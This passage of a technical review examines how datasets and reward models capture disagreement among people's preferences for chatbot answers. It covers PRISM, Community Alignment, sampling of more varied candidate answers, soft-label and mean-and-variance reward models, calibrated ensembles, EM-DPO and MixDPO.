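The choice of participants affected which models ranked highest. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among people in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among people in Asia. Random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance. In another analysis, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone in the US. When 100 white people chose, the population as a whole did at least as well as when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white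 people did worse.

In the US sample, no model's answer had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among those on the screen. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model will satisfy everyone, which may be true, but the 45% figure is weak evidence for it. A model's answers vary in quality from one prompt to the next, so several models of similar ability would each produce the favourite some of the time even if all participants had the same tastes.

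PRISM is also poorly suited to estimating p* for a particular pair of answers, because participants wrote their own prompts and only one person rated each set of answers. Some participants asked nearly the same question (seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, for example), and their ratings still differed, but the models wrote new answers each time. PRISM's strength is that it links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile, which allowed researchers to return to some participants in 2025 and compare them with simulated users.

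### Why more annotators cannot reveal a missing preference

Zhang and colleagues, who devised the coverage measure for candidate sets, begin their case for more varied answers with the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that speaks of their faith as a source of strength, while others would want a secular one, such as that healing takes time. If every candidate answer is secular, the religious users have to choose one of them, and their labels look the same as everyone else's.

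The linear reward model shows why more annotators would not help. A person's choice depends on β·d, where β represents their tastes and d the differences between the two answers. If A and B are equally secular, the religious entry in d is zero, so the person's taste for religious replies has no effect on the choice, however strong it is. A million labels on such pairs would contain no more information about that taste than ten. The theorem about choices among three options also requires answers that differ in every relevant direction.

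A rare kind of answer causes a milder version of the problem. If a model writes a religious reply 4% of the time, only about 8% of independently sampled pairs contain one religious and one secular reply. The other 92% of the annotation budget is spent on pairs that cannot show whether annotators prefer religious or secular replies.

### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

To find out whether this happens with everyday requests, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast. For 70% of the prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect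 for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy and diversity.

Each participant saw 20 of the prompts, with four answers to each. Three were hand-picked, one from each end of the dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. A person's score on a dimension was the average over the answers they chose.

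In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced position, with many people on either side. The countries resembled one another, although the same two dimensions separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday, nonpolitical prompts may explain the difference. Most of the variation was within countries, so adding countries to a dataset would not have been enough to capture it.

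The 21 models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues report that these scores matched 41% of human preference scores, counting a person as a match if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. A single more traditional model could therefore have raised the figure, which doesn't measure the share of answers that people would like. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

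The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer over the three purposely varied ones. Participants did so 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. The default usually leaned towards self-expression, so including it would have given that side two of the four candidates. Excluding it makes sense for measuring people's values, but it means that the 41% doesn't measure how many people ordinary answers satisfy.

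The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, each participant saw about seven on each, and an average American's score would come from about three choices after the defaults were removed. Scores would then have a standard deviation of 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale even if people picked at random among the other three answers. Some of the spread between people is therefore noise, and we can't infer from the scores how many people have stable traditional or secular tastes. The scores are better evidence that people often choose traditional and survival answers when these are available.

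### Asking one model for four different answers

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, by sampling several times from one model or once from each of several models. Sets of four answers generated this way contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, on average across the models. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help, since a model can vary its wording a lot and still express the same values.

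Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They use a single instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four answers together, so each can differ from those before it. When a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, four independent answers from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind. Of the four it wrote together, one welcomed a break, one offered to talk through the task, one warned that chatting might be another way to delay, and one defended slowing down.

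| Share of sets with at least one answer of this kind | Four independent answers | Four answers written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

The instruction does not mention either kind of value. If all independent answers were equally likely to be traditional, 15% coverage would mean each had about a 4% chance, and reaching 60% would take about 23 independent answers per prompt, more than any annotator could reasonably compare. The true number would be higher, because some prompts are more likely than others to produce traditional answers.

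Coverage could still be better, since 40% of the sets written together contained no traditional answer. The method also depends on what the model associates with the word "diverse", so it can bring out values that the model rarely expresses by default, but will miss any outside that association. Some of the additions may be caricatures. Even religious people may reject an answer that brings religion into a question about travel, because it is irrelevant. Movva and colleagues found that annotators in Community Alignment rejected answers about environmental sustainability, which were irrelevant in the same way.

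Using answers written by people avoids relying on a model to simulate their values. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its sets of candidate answers from Reddit comments. It favours comments that are relevant to the request but unlike those already chosen, and it mixes popular with unpopular comments and positive with negative ones. It also rejects any comment too similar to another in the set. However, it measures similarity with embeddings, which can place opposite opinions close together, so this filter may discard some of the opposing opinions that annotators need to see.

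### Tuning experiments with a model as the annotator

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied answers make a preference easier to learn. For PRISM's opening prompts, they prepared three sets of answers: independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together.

GPT-4o supplied all the labels in these experiments. For each of the four values, it compared the answers in pairs and the researchers marked the best match as the winner. They then tuned two Llama models towards that value with several methods, including DPO. The same GPT-4o judge compared each tuned model's answers with those of the original model, so a win rate of 50% means that tuning had no effect. These are the results for DPO on the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters:

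| Target value | Llama, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | Llama, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The gain comes largely from giving the judge answers that differ. When the judge saw no difference, the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily, so a set of four similar replies produced a random label. Even the two values that models usually express became easier to learn, because the sets now contained answers without them.

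The varied answers did not always beat PRISM's originals, although Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as holding across every method and value. When they showed the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented choices instead of training it, its win rate was 43% with the varied answers and 49% with the originals. Gains for secular-rational values were modest, with win rates between 55% and 70% after training. The comparison with PRISM's answers is also not entirely fair, because Kirk and colleagues told their models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves less room for values to show. The comparison between the two Llama sets is fairer, and in that comparison the varied answers did better every time.

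Using one judge for both labelling and scoring is acceptable for comparing candidate sets, since its mistakes affect all three sets. The judge's labels matched hand labels on 86% of 120 test pairs for the first dimension and 78% for the second. But a model tuned to GPT-4o's judgments of traditional values may not appeal to people who hold those values. Each experiment also had a single target, so none tested whether a model trained on varied answers can predict a split in preferences, such as 70% of people preferring one reply and 30% another. The experiments show that the usual candidate sets can make a preference nearly unlearnable even when the labels follow it consistently.

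### The Community Alignment dataset

For the released dataset, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the five countries and told them to follow their own opinion, not what they thought the company would value. For each opening prompt, annotators chose the best of four answers, three that Llama had written together and one default answer. They then continued the conversation for one to three more turns, choosing among four varied answers each time.

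| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None | 2,582 |
| Written feedback | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

The design meets several of the conditions theorists set for learning about a mixed population. Annotators choose among more than two answers, and the dataset records which choices came from the same person. The 2,582 shared prompts let researchers observe disagreement directly. Ten annotators are too few to measure p* precisely on one prompt, but the errors average out when researchers test a model's calibration over many prompts.

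The shared prompts omit many of the subjects on which people probably disagree most. Zhang and colleagues generated them with Llama and told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech, misinformation, and human and civil rights. Annotators could raise some of these subjects in their own prompts, but then nobody else judged the same answers. PRISM has many controversial conversations but almost no overlap between raters. A researcher therefore cannot use either dataset to learn how 20 people react to the same answer about abortion.

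Recruiting a representative sample was also difficult. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to write their reasons in English even when they judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese. About half of the French annotators and 42% of the Americans had at least some graduate education. In India, 69% of annotators were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country by age, gender and ethnicity, but warn that it does not correct for education.

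Researchers have worried that training on personal preferences rewards answers that simply agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested for this in English-language comparisons from Community Alignment in which the user had made a claim. The chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. It was the single most agreeable of the four answers in only 4.8% of sets. These results are reassuring about training on the dataset, but they are limited evidence about whether people prefer agreeable answers, because the two answers were equally agreeable in 68% of pairs. Answers that differ in the values they express may differ little in whether they tell users they are right.

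Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions do not describe all human values. Two are enough for their negative result, because a method that misses such broad differences is clearly inadequate. Their positive result is less general, because the experiments measured only those two dimensions, and with an imperfect judge. Examples suggest that the varied answers also differ in other ways, but the experiments do not show whether the method would help with preferences about humour, bluntness or how readily a model refuses.

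### Asking people what they want in their own words

Free-text questions can reveal preferences that no candidate answer represents. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe a better reply if none of the candidates suited them, and they wrote ideal replies to four more prompts. The researchers used these texts to decide which values the main survey should cover. In the bereavement example, a religious user could explain in one sentence what the secular candidates lacked.

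PRISM's survey asked all participants to instruct an imaginary AI model in two to five sentences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the 1,500 replies. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted verifiable facts, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted expert sources or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

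People disagreed more openly about how human a model should seem. Of the 229 people who mentioned this, 57% wanted human-like behaviour, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed views. One participant wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while another found the idea "very creepy". Among the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them.

Many participants attached conditions to their preferences, such as no abusive language unless the user asked for it, or a professional tone at work and a looser one in stories. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that binary comparisons cannot capture these conditions, but such comparisons can capture at least some of them, because a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. If a dataset includes some prompts that ask for slang and others that do not, the labels can teach a model when slang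 is welcome. Free-text responses can help designers choose which prompts to include. Different ideas of truthfulness do not always conflict, since one answer can both cite its sources and admit uncertainty. The disagreement about human-like behaviour is harder to resolve, because any single score for a warm, chatty reply will be wrong for one of the two groups.

The percentages are approximate, because two people who coded the same tenth of the replies agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. The replies averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as whatever came to mind first. Someone who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

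People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between how important PRISM participants rated a quality in the survey and how much they later said it influenced their choices. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, and nine of those answers contained errors. In two cases, participants had picked the answer with the most mistakes. They may have valued accuracy but been unable to recognise it. In that case, what people say they want is a better guide to their preferences than what they choose, though choices are better evidence of whether they enjoy a tone or style once they see it.

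Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a single comparison cannot capture priorities such as equal treatment, which depend on what happens in other cases. For example, a user may want a chatbot to give men and women the same career advice, but no single pair of answers shows whether it does. Flanigan and Si also argue that forcing a choice can distort the judgement of someone torn between two strong priorities. They recommend asking people about their priorities directly.

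Written feedback can also reduce the number of comparisons each person has to make. *From Weights to Words* restricts its preference model to a few named dimensions, and a language model judges where each option falls on them. The preference model then has far fewer weights to learn for each person, so it needs fewer comparisons. This reduction depends on choosing the right dimensions, because the model will miss a preference that fits none of them, just as comparisons over a narrow candidate set would.

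### Choosing whom to ask next

Few projects can ask every person every question, so researchers have begun to use models to choose the people whose answers would be most informative. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, choose both the next question and the people who will answer it. They train a language model on earlier responses to predict how a person will answer. The system uses this model to pick the question whose replies are expected to most reduce uncertainty about other answers. A second model groups people by their backgrounds and past answers, and the system puts the question to the person at the centre of each group. It then fills in probable answers for everyone else and repeats the process.

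On the CES election survey, with a budget to question 10% of respondents, the method improved predictions of the population's answers by more than 12% in relative terms. Ding and colleagues tested it on opinion surveys, and choices between chatbot answers may be harder to predict from people's backgrounds. Questioning the most central member of each group could also miss people with unusual combinations of views, and the system would fill in their answers from their neighbours' answers.

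A related method starts with synthetic labels for everyone and spends the human budget on correcting them. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) have one language model predict each person's choice from a profile. Three other models make the same predictions, and any disagreement between them and the first model suggests an error. With $\hat p$ for the first model's predicted probability that the person prefers A, and $\hat\mu$ for the average prediction of the others, the estimated error is

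$$s=\hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^{\,2}$$

If all the models predict 0.9, s is 0.09. If the first predicts 0.9 and the others average 0.5, s is 0.41, so asking that person is more useful. The method then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the current labels represent badly, and to any group the developer wants to favour. In the main setting, someone whose labels score 0.77 for accuracy gets about 26% more weight than someone whose labels score 0.82.

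With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, the tuned models achieved 75–86% of the average improvement from having true labels for all of them. An existing method that ignores who benefits achieved 50–59%. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the population sent that group more than a third of the labelling budget, but the choice of whom to favour made little difference after training. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, no measure of accuracy varied by more than 0.13 percentage points.

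The "true" labels in these training experiments were synthetic, from a dataset of invented personas. Thirteen people ranked some of the tuned models' answers and placed this method ahead of random selection, but they judged which answer suited a described persona, not which one they preferred themselves. The experiments therefore show that the method can find where one model's predictions differ from another synthetic source. Real users could reveal errors that all the models share, which invented personas may hide. If all four models predict 0.9 for someone whose true probability is 0.1, the estimated error is still 0.09 while the actual error is 0.73, so the system is unlikely to ask that person. Such shared errors seem likely, since the 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' survey leaned towards the same values. Reserving part of the budget for people chosen at random would give a developer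 a chance of finding them.

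## Training on human labels that keep disagreement

Extra votes on a pair of answers help training only if a reward model can learn from the disagreement in them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training two Bradley–Terry reward models on each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One learned from the majority label on each pair, and the other from every annotator's label separately. All four started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The table shows each model's average confidence, on held-out pairs, in the answer it scored higher, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty.

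| How annotators voted | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

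On MultiPref, the confidence of the model trained on majority labels was about the same on contested pairs (0.798) as on agreed ones (0.786). Training on every label lowered these figures to 0.663 and 0.669, which are still nearly equal. A model whose confidence matched the share of votes would have been close to 1 on agreed pairs and no higher than 0.75 on contested ones, where at least one of the four annotators dissented. On HelpSteer2, confidence was only 0.03 or 0.04 lower on contested pairs.

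### Why keeping every label was not enough

The training loss itself does favour the right split. Suppose m annotators judge a pair and k of them choose A. With Δ for the score gap between A and B, their log losses add up to

$$-k\log\sigma(\Delta)-(m-k)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Dividing by m and writing p for k/m gives the soft-label loss:

$$L(\Delta)=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

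*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines p as an estimate of the true preference probability, p*.

The slope of the loss is

$$L'(\Delta)=\sigma(\Delta)-p$$

The slope is zero where σ(Δ) = p, which means Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the only minimum because the slope increases with Δ. For the 7–3 vote on the cancelled dinner, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a majority label, p is 1 and the slope never reaches zero, so the gap keeps widening.

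The loss equals the entropy of the votes plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted split is from the observed one (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). The entropy is therefore the lowest loss any model can reach.

A reward model has to predict how votes will split on new pairs from the text alone, which is difficult. Suppose the longer answer gets 65% of votes across a dataset because people agree about length on some prompts and disagree on others. A model that detects length but cannot distinguish these two kinds of prompts does best by predicting 65% for the longer answer every time.

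The MultiPref results fit this explanation. The model trained on every label matched 64.8% of individual votes with an average confidence of 0.647, so it was well calibrated overall. The model trained on majority labels was overconfident, matching 66.3% of votes with an average confidence of 0.762. Keeping every label corrected the overconfidence, but the model's confidence still did not distinguish contested pairs from the rest. Both models were less confident about pairs that most annotators called ties, so they could identify answers of similar quality. Contested answers often differ conspicuously, for example in length or format, and such differences change the score.

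Even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would give two answers the same score if labels split evenly between them, whether users were divided or indifferent. Researchers have tried to represent that difference by giving each answer's score a variance, training several reward models, or inferring types of annotator.

### A mean and a variance for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each answer's single score with a distribution of scores, which represents how much different people value it. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. It treats a person's scores for two answers as independent draws from normal distributions, so the predicted share who prefer A is

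$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to each recorded choice. Another version outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores, so it can also represent an answer that people either love or hate.

Both versions need only ordinary binary labels, without annotator identifiers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested them on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained on each half and on the two combined, without telling the model which criterion applied. They then calculated

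$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means}+\text{average of the variances}}$$

A low r² means that, by the model's estimate, much of the variation in scores comes from factors outside its input. For the version that uses a normal distribution, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combination. The version with fixed scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values on the combined data show that the method can detect a mixture of two criteria. The values depend heavily on the version, so r² is useful for comparing datasets with one kind of model but does not measure how much of the variation comes from disagreement. The combined data also mixes two deliberately opposed sets of instructions, which are easier to detect than ordinary differences in taste.

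Binary labels contain little information about an answer's variance. When two answers have equal means, the formula gives 50% for any standard deviations, so an even split doesn't show how large they are. Estimating them requires comparisons with other answers. Suppose a gentle reply has a mean of 0, and a poor reply has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. If people mostly agree about the gentle reply, giving it a standard deviation of 1, it wins 92% of the time. If its standard deviation is 4, it wins only 69% of the time. Most datasets compare each answer with very few others, so the model has to estimate variance by generalising from similar answers.

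Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a mean-and-variance model on all the annotators' graded labels. The model treats a difference between two scores of less than 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted probabilities of these labels to the annotators' votes. If the two scores have equal means and their difference has a standard deviation of 3, the model predicts that about 31% of people will significantly prefer each answer. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it predicts that about 90% will report a tie. Graded labels on a single pair can thus show whether people are divided or indifferent, which binary labels cannot do.

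To rank pairs by how contested they are, Zhang and colleagues compared the gap between the means with the two standard deviations. For Bradley–Terry models, they treated a confidence closer to 0.5 as a sign of disagreement. They scored the rankings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks above a randomly chosen agreed pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

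| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, binary choices | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

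The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. On MultiPref, accuracy did not fall. On HelpSteer2, the model with the largest gain predicts how many annotators will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and its accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than the Bradley–Terry model's.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for a filter. If the model's scores for contested and agreed pairs followed normal distributions of equal width, a cut-off that caught half of the contested pairs would also flag about a third of the agreed ones. The model may be accurate enough to choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but not to replace their votes.

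### Fixing the scale of the variance

Mean-and-variance models trained on binary choices have another problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. A single factor for the whole dataset would be fairly harmless, because it would not change which of two answers is more divisive. But annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the factor could differ between prompts, and the standard deviations would then not show which prompts divide people most.

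The paper's remedy is to judge each answer separately against a low and a high quality threshold, which it calls anchors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who place an answer above thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

With thresholds of −1 and 1, if 84% of people place a reply above the low threshold and 16% above the high one, its mean score is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the shares for another reply are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 3.9, so people disagree much more about the second reply. Two yes-or-no questions about each reply are therefore enough to identify its mean and standard deviation, provided that people's scores follow a normal distribution.

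The paper trained on soft labels from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, together with anchor labels that came from models rather than from people. Either Skywork, an existing reward model, or a DeepSeek language model scored each answer, and fixed percentiles of those scores served as the thresholds. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, the anchored versions picked the better answer in 78–82% of cases on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The soft-label Bradley–Terry model did so in 71.7% of cases, the majority-label one in 75.9%, and a mean-and-variance model without anchors in 73.2%.

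This gain may come from the outside judge rather than from better variance estimates. The anchored models learned from a strong judge that the baselines did not have, and that extra information would probably help any reward model. RewardBench also tests whether a model picks a known winner, not whether it predicts a split. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the soft-label Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref was slightly more accurate than the version anchored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (59.3% vs. 58.2%).

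The source of the anchors also changes what the variance means. An outside judge gives each answer one score, so its labels contain no disagreement between people. If the reward model predicted that score perfectly, training on the anchor labels would push the standard deviation toward zero, even for an answer that divides users. Human anchor labels would make the method a more convincing measure of divisiveness, and asking the two extra questions would take little effort.

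Developers can also use the variance to choose between answers. In the paper, selecting the best of several answers by a low percentile of the predicted distribution, instead of by the mean, produced answers that a separate reward model scored higher. This method penalises answers whose value is uncertain. It would also penalise an answer that a minority loves and others dislike, so it is better suited to a model that has to give everyone the same answer than to one that should offer a range.

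### Ensembles whose votes match the annotators'

A developer who wants to offer several tuned models needs several reward models to train them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains an ensemble of reward models with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the models that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the dinner example, models with a combined weight of 0.7 should score the blunt reply higher. The method needs several votes on each pair but no annotator identifiers.

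An ensemble does not need a reward model for every user. If k randomly chosen people each supplied a reward model that matched their preferences, and all had equal weight, the expected squared error on a pair would be

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}$$

Twenty-five reward models would therefore bring the average squared error down to 0.01 or less, regardless of population size. But the paper proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

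In practice, the method adds one reward model at a time:

1. It fits a reward model to the vote shares. Suppose that this model favours the blunt reply, so the ensemble predicts a share of 1.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the observed share of 0.7, which leaves an error of −0.3.
3. It trains the next reward model on these errors, which pushes that model towards the gentle reply on this pair.
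4. It adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. If the two models disagree, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 match the vote exactly.

The paper repeated this process up to eight times on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, a collection of judgements about summaries. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower squared error than any single reward model could achieve. Improvement slowed after about six reward models.

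This comparison treats a single reward model as assigning 100% probability to one answer, so its squared error on a 7–3 pair is at least 0.3², or 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model that predicts 70% would have an error of zero, so the result does not show that an ensemble predicts votes better than one reward model trained on soft labels. The comparison is more relevant to the tuned models, because heavy tuning on one reward nearly eliminates the less popular answer.

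The benchmark is also easy to beat on divided data. A reward model paired with its exact opposite, each with a weight of 0.5, predicts an even split on every pair. If a share m of annotators chose the majority answer, this useless ensemble has a squared error of (m − 0.5)², while the best single reward model has (1 − m)². The difference is

$$(1-m)^2-(m-0.5)^2=0.75-m$$

The useless ensemble therefore beats the ideal single model whenever the average majority share is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The ideal single model is hard to beat in one respect, because it picks its winners using the held-out votes. Still, the results on PersonalLLM (76%) and Reddit TL;DR (84%), where the share is above 75%, are better evidence that the ensembles learned where people disagree. PersonalLLM's votes come from reward models, so Reddit TL;DR, with 3,217 pairs, is the stronger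 test on human votes.

The members of each ensemble learned different preferences. Their rankings of 100 answers to each of 50 prompts differed considerably, though least on Reddit TL;DR. But many different mixtures of people produce the same vote shares, so a reward model with a weight of 0.3 doesn't necessarily represent any 30% of users. It might combine the preferences of people who disagree with the majority about length with those of other people who disagree about politics. Users could still try the tuned models and choose the one they like.

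### Types of annotator

Annotator identifiers let researchers look for groups of people who disagree with the majority in similar ways. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with EM-DPO, which assumes that each annotator belongs to one of K unknown types and trains a language model for each type. It uses expectation–maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating which type each annotator belongs to and refitting the model for each type.

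In the expectation step, EM-DPO estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. Let $\eta_k$ be the current estimate of type k's share of the population, and let $P_k(j)$ be the probability that type k's model gives to the annotator's j-th choice. Then

$$\gamma_k=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(j)}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\prod_j P_l(j)}$$

Suppose there are two equally common types of people, one that picks gentle replies 88% of the time and one that picks them 12% of the time. Someone who picks a gentle reply once has an 88% chance of belonging to the gentle type. The chance is 99.7% after three gentle picks out of three, and 88% after two out of three. A few picks per person can be enough to identify their type when the types differ this much, but similar types require many more.

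In the maximisation step, EM-DPO retrains each type's language model with DPO, weighting each annotator's choices by the probability $\gamma_k$. It also updates $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_k$ across annotators. The two steps then repeat. If the language models started out identical, they would all fit each annotator equally well and would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin with a rough grouping of annotators, and acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this starting point.

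The EM-DPO experiments used simulated users with opinions drawn from national polls. Each of the 1,500 training users belonged to one of four countries and answered 32 questions, with answers sampled from that country's poll results. The table shows how often the best model for each country ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one.

| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
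|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO, countries unknown | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate models, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO was more accurate than a single model for simulated users from Britain (the smallest group) and Pakistan, but slightly less accurate for those from the other two countries. Its average accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for the single model. Even knowing every user's country raised the average only to 74.0%, so there was little room for improvement. Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise that EM-DPO also widened the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers in all four countries. A wider gap means that a model is more confident, but EM-DPO was not more accurate in every country.

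A developer who can deploy only one model can combine the types by minimising the largest regret any type has relative to its own model. The method repeatedly increases the training weight of whichever type has the largest regret. On the polling data, the largest regret was 1.73, against 3.18 for ordinary DPO. It also fell from 4.14 to 3.44 on the simulated personalities used to test choices among three options. These figures are based on the rewards implied by the models EM-DPO learned, so their accuracy depends on how well EM-DPO identified the types. Both experiments used only simulated users. Real annotators may not fall into a few distinct groups, and Chidambaram and colleagues themselves expect preferences to vary continuously.

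*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) allows preferences to vary continuously, but only in strength. In DPO, a fixed number β controls how sharply choices depend on the difference between two answers. MixDPO draws β from a distribution that it learns during training, without annotator identifiers. Because β is always positive, every simulated annotator leans towards the same answer, though some choose it more consistently than others. The three dinner users who want gentleness would therefore look like people with a weak preference for bluntness. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

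On PRISM, MixDPO raised the win rate of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, from 51.1% with ordinary DPO to 59.6% or 62.3%, depending on the distribution used for β. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers against those of the same model before preference tuning. The gamma distribution did best on PRISM, but on Anthropic's HH data its win rate was only 58.2%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary DPO. The gain therefore depends on matching the distribution to the dataset, and it is not evidence that the tuned model serves people with opposing tastes.

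### Who rates, on what scale, and how disagreements are resolved

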